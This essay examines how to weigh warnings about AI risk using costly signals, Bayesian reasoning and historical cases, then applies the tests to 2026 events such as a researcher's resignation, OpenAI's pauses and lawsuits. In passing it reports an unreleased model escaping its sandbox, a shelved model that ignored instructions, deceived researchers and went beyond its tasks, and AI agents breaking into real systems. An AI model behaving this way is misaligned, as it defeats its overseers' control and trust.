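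A costly signal is an act so expensive that a speaker would be unlikely to perform it without believing the message. For example, suppose a ten-year warranty lets a manufacturer charge $100 more for a washing machine, and each repair costs $400. If 5% of a good manufacturer's machines break, the warranty costs $20 a machine and earns the company $80. If 60% of a bad manufacturer's machines break, the warranty costs $240 and loses the company $140. Only the good manufacturer will offer it, so customers can learn something about a machine's quality from its warranty even if they trust neither company.

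An act is good evidence that someone believes their own warning only if a person who didn't believe it would lose more by doing the same. A chief executive who flies to Geneva to give a speech about AI spends time and money, but he would spend the same if he thought the danger was nonsense. Resigning is a better signal, because a researcher who thought the danger was imaginary would give up a salary for nothing, unless he expected fame or a better job to follow.

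### What a costly warning is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much difference the cost can make. In the earlier example, a speaker who profits from alarm, and warns 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% if it is not, raised a listener's estimate from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 14%. Now suppose the warning would cost the speaker her job. She might give it only 30% of the time if the danger were real, and 5% of the time if it were not:

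new odds = 1/9 × (0.30 ÷ 0.05) = 6/9, which is a probability of 40%

She is less likely than the salesman to warn anyone, whether or not there is a danger. But her warning is better evidence of danger, because she is six times as likely to give it when the danger is real as when it isn't, while he is only one and a half times as likely.

If the speaker who profits from alarm says nothing, the probability that the danger is real falls from 10% to under 3%, because he would almost certainly have mentioned a real one. If the employee says nothing, it falls only to about 8%, because most people in her position would keep quiet even if the danger were real.

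These numbers are invented, and the 5% depends on how often sincere people are wrong. If 20% of employees, rather than 5%, would give up their jobs over a danger that did not exist, the employee's warning would raise the probability to only 14%, the same as the salesman's. A sacrifice is evidence that people believe their own warning, but they can still be wrong, as William Miller's followers were.

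When several people gave something up to make the same warning, their warnings are stronger evidence than one alone only if they reached their views independently. Two employees who reached the same view separately would raise the probability from 40% to 80%, but it would stay at 40% if one had simply believed the other. Many real cases fall in between. People who read the same blogs, move in the same circles and take money from the same donors may each have studied the evidence, but they are likely to make the same mistakes. This is true of much of the AI safety field, and of investors who reassure each other on podcasts.

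### Six tests

| Test | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the speaker | The speaker loses money, work or friends by speaking | People also make sacrifices for false beliefs |
| Agreement between private and public statements | Emails and internal reports match what the speaker tells the public | Outsiders may not see the documents for decades |
| Specific, checkable predictions | The speaker gives a date, a number or an event | A vague warning can be right and a precise one wrong |
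| Independent confirmation | People with other employers, funders and evidence agree | Apparent outsiders may share a source |
| Willingness to revise | The speaker says what would change his mind | A request for more research can postpone a decision for ever |
| Remedies that bind the speaker | The speaker's own company would have to obey the proposed rule | A leading company may gain from a rule that slows everyone |

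A speaker's sacrifices, private statements and support for binding remedies mostly help readers judge whether the speaker is sincere. Checkable predictions and independent confirmation are better guides to whether a claim is true, so readers who can use those two have less need of the others.

Dario Amodei's unemployment forecast, for example, is a prediction that people can check, while an executive's vague statement that AI made layoffs necessary is not. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* blames statements like the executive's, known as AI washing, for overblown fears about employment.

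### Cigarettes, the Year 2000 and nuclear power

Tobacco companies reassured the public, but their own documents later contradicted them. In December 1953 cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and, as Kayser-Bril recounts, decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings on smoking directly. The next month they announced in more than 400 newspapers that they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for research. But a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had reviewed the studies for the company in 1953 and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive, yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they believed it was not.

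Comparing private and public statements would have exposed the tobacco companies, but the public could not do this until the 1990s, when a paralegal leaked thousands of pages and lawsuits forced the release of millions more. Judging the companies by whether they seemed willing to revise their views would have misled people, because a company that pays for research looks open-minded. Independent confirmation worked much sooner, since separate teams in Britain and the United States both linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950.

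Many of the consultants who warned about the Year 2000 computer problem also sold repairs, but their motive was a poor guide to whether the problem was real. Many programs stored years as two digits, so a computer calculating the age of someone born in 1970 might subtract 70 from 00 and get −70. The prediction had an exact date, and engineers could easily confirm the defect by setting a test computer's clock forward to see what failed. Banks, airlines and governments did this separately.

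Governments and companies spent something like $300 billion on Y2K repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little broke. The United States did lose information from some spy satellites for several days, and a computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The economist John Quiggin later pointed out that countries that had done little to prepare also had few serious failures, which suggests that much of the money was wasted. The defect was real, but many people exaggerated its consequences. Ed Yourdon, a respected software engineer, moved from New York to New Mexico partly because he feared widespread breakdown. Anyone who took his willingness to move as proof that he was right would have prepared for a collapse that never came.

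There is some truth in Andrew Ng's claim that oil companies created the fear of nuclear power. Robert O. Anderson, who ran the oil company Atlantic Richfield, gave money to help start Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against nuclear power. Rod Adams, a nuclear advocate, has collected other examples, including an advertisement by heating-oil dealers against a reactor on Long Island.

But oil companies also invested in nuclear power. Gulf Oil bought a reactor developer, Exxon made nuclear fuel, and Kerr-McGee mined uranium. In American electricity generation, nuclear power competed mainly with coal, not oil. Utilities began cancelling reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Some donations were real, but Ng infers a much larger campaign from them than these examples support. His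 point that the fear led to deaths is stronger. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, so more reactors would probably have prevented more.

David Brower, who founded Friends of the Earth, would have passed the cost test because he had just lost his job as head of the Sierra Club, partly for opposing a nuclear plant in California. Yet coal has killed far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity. A reader who dismissed Brower because of Anderson's donation might have reached a sensible view of nuclear power, but for a bad reason, since the donation had no bearing on how safe the reactors were.

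### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have become his to keep. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Mills (2026) quotes him as saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has shares in OpenAI, where he worked before Anthropic.

The Daily Wire, a conservative American news site, argues that his resignation could be a marketing stunt because of the OpenAI shares. The shares would gain value if investors took his warning as proof of AI's power, but they would probably lose value if governments did what he asks. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he called for limiting training to 5% of AI computing at Stanford University in November. A company that used half its computing for training would have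 to cut that amount by 90%. His resignation is therefore a fairly costly signal, though he has not given up his whole stake in the industry.

Coxon also weakened his own case by admitting to Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that his concern was about what competitive pressure would do later. Someone who only wanted to cause alarm would probably have left that out. The admission also means he is making a forecast, not reporting wrongdoing. He had less time to observe Anthropic than some readers thought. A headline on Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) referred to three years at "the lab", but he spent most of that time at OpenAI.

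One of his predictions is easy to check. He told technically minded students at Stanford that they had about a year to contribute to AI development before AI took over improving itself. If frontier developers still depend on human researchers in November 2027, he was wrong about the timing. He is also now a campaigner. He told Grayson that people need to start "publicly freaking out more", so he has a reason to choose frightening words even if he believes them.

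The Daily Wire's best point is about independence. It quotes the researcher Parker Thayer, who found that officers of three groups seeking stricter AI rules shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The Daily Wire concludes that the resignation was "an op" to win regulation that would help Anthropic.

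Thayer's evidence is a good reason not to treat the three groups as independent sources. It doesn't show that Anthropic sent Coxon, who denied coordinating with anyone. People in a small field often follow each other online, and the *Wall Street Journal* had published the story about 20 minutes before his post. A month later, Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the three groups, publicly criticised Anthropic's draft bill, which would be odd if Encode were working on Anthropic's behalf.

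AI companies and the people who investigate them can also share financial interests. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The next wave of such funding, $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Safety groups could receive more money if AI companies' valuations rise. That might tempt them to be lenient with the companies or to exaggerate AI's power, but it would not tempt them to frighten investors away.

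### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites concern over the attack on Hugging Face and over early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical". The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

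OpenAI says the pause set it back against competitors. Eleven days is about a tenth of the 3.6 months that METR estimates AI time horizons take to double, so the setback was real but small. OpenAI also had a legal reason to stop. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training and would not resume until it had more safeguards. A company that stops voluntarily may hope the judge will see no need for an order.

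Cancelling a product probably cost more. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to the *Wall Street Journal* (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

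OpenAI cancelled a model it had already paid to train, which lost it sales, and told the public about a fault that its own staff had found. Tobacco companies kept selling their products and hid what their own researchers had found. But customers wouldn't want an assistant that lies to them, so OpenAI may have cancelled the model for ordinary commercial reasons. The decision is good evidence that the company took the fault seriously, but much weaker evidence that it fears human extinction. The model's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. This is consistent with OpenAI having used the delay to improve the model's behaviour, though outsiders can't compare the two models because they never received the cancelled one.

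OpenAI has also proposed rules that could delay its own work. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. But the company treats full safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation, as an aspiration.

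OpenAI's November proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people, *People must remain in control of the future*, is vaguer. The company suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It gives no figure for the first limit and does not specify what evidence a developer would need to go beyond it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI could still add the numbers, but until it does, nobody can show that it has exceeded the limits.

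### Companies that warn and keep building

Critics find it suspicious that executives warn of extinction while they continue to build AI. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium kept to it. Elon Musk had incorporated his AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the letter. But the letter asked everyone to stop together, so a signatory could support it and still keep building because the others had not stopped.

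Continuing to build AI is still weak evidence that executives don't believe their own warnings. Suppose one of five developers thinks there is a 10% chance that the race will end in catastrophe. If it alone stopped, the chance might fall to 9.5%, or even rise if it was the most careful of the five. It would also lose its business. An executive would therefore probably keep building whether the warnings were sincere or cynical.

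In his resignation post, which The Daily Wire quotes, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. At Stanford he said that companies give only "lip service" to slowing down, to keep their employees from leaving. If he is right, executives are much more honest about the danger than about what they would do to reduce it.

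If AI companies invented the danger to sell products, their private documents should be calmer than their public statements. The few that are available do not show this. In a May 2015 email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and wanted someone other than Google to develop it first. In 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The emails suggest that both men were worried before OpenAI had anything to sell. They can't show what either man believes today, when each runs a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

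### The lawsuit that quotes the warnings

For years executives could talk about extinction at little legal risk. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models, and their complaint quotes the companies' leaders. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's 2023 remark about "civilization destruction".

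The complaint also uses a remark Altman made in 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports the full remark, in which Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The second half makes the remark sound more like a joke than a considered forecast, which is a reason not to treat every quoted warning as serious testimony.

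The lawsuit makes it riskier for executives to give new warnings. Anthropic had told investors in its IPO filing that its position on safety might bring a backlash, and now plaintiffs are using its chief executive's words in court. Warnings that executives give despite this risk deserve somewhat more weight than earlier ones. If executives stop giving them, that should not reassure readers much, because a company's lawyers would advise silence whether or not the danger was real.

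Quoting Amodei's estimate in a legal complaint adds no evidence about AI, because it is still only his estimate. The plaintiffs also cite incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, and a court can examine those. If the lawsuit gets far enough, the companies may have to hand over internal documents, as tobacco companies did. Those documents could show whether executives say the same things in private.

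Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development. The companies are also being sued for going ahead with it. Even talking about a joint slowdown has become riskier for them, which makes such talk slightly stronger evidence that they mean it.

### A warning from Beijing

A warning is more convincing when people with conflicting interests agree on it. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

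The Chinese Communist Party has no interest in raising Anthropic's share price, and it opposes the controls on chip exports that Amodei wants to tighten. A desire to sell Claude can't explain why both warn about loss of control. But China would gain if American companies slowed down, because its own developers trail them, and a government that already controls the internet closely may welcome a reason to control AI.

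The essay may also rely on the same evidence as the American warnings. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved American models, and American and British organisations investigated them. If the essay's conclusions came from those investigations, it is a second opinion on the same facts. Evidence that Chinese models had escaped their developers' control would be more convincing, especially if the Chinese government published it, because it would embarrass the country's industry.

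### People who call the fear baseless

At Stanford, Coxon said that Jensen Huang and David Sacks "only say things that benefit their stock price". Sacks uses the same argument against Coxon, and it is equally weak in both cases.

Suppose an investor in AI would call the fear baseless 95% of the time if there were no danger and 80% of the time if there were, and would otherwise give a warning. If a listener thought the chance of danger was 10%, the investor's reassurance would lower that estimate only to about 8.6%. A warning would raise it to about 31%, because he would be four times as likely to give one if the danger were real.

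Officials can have a stake in fast development too. A president may get credit for rising share prices and for staying ahead of China, while a catastrophe might not come until after he has left office. Donald Trump's "hoax" posts included no testable prediction. When he later softened his position, he cited no new evidence for the change, so readers have little to judge it by.

Some sceptics have made testable claims. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. His failed prediction is a reason to be less confident in his judgement of what AI can't do, though it doesn't refute his view that the risk of extinction is negligible. Failed predictions of AI takeover should likewise count against the people who make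 them.

Another reassurance from The Daily Wire is that companies have no incentive to end humanity because they want customers. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks executives want to kill people, but it doesn't address the fear of losing control, which is about accidents. Nuclear plants have melted down even though their owners had every reason to prevent it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better case for calm than Huang or Sacks. As university researchers, they have less to gain from fast development, and they explain which safeguards they expect to work and why. Readers can compare those expectations with what happens when companies use the safeguards.

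Investors who are certain that AI can't cause a catastrophe could back that claim with money, as a manufacturer does with a warranty, by supporting a law that made developers pay for any catastrophe their models caused and carry insurance against it. If the investors are right, developers would never have to pay for a catastrophe. Andreessen Horowitz instead opposed California's SB 1047, partly because of its effect on developers of open-weight models. Opposing liability doesn't prove that an investor has private doubts, because even groundless lawsuits are expensive, and insurers might charge a lot just because they have no past cases to base a price on.
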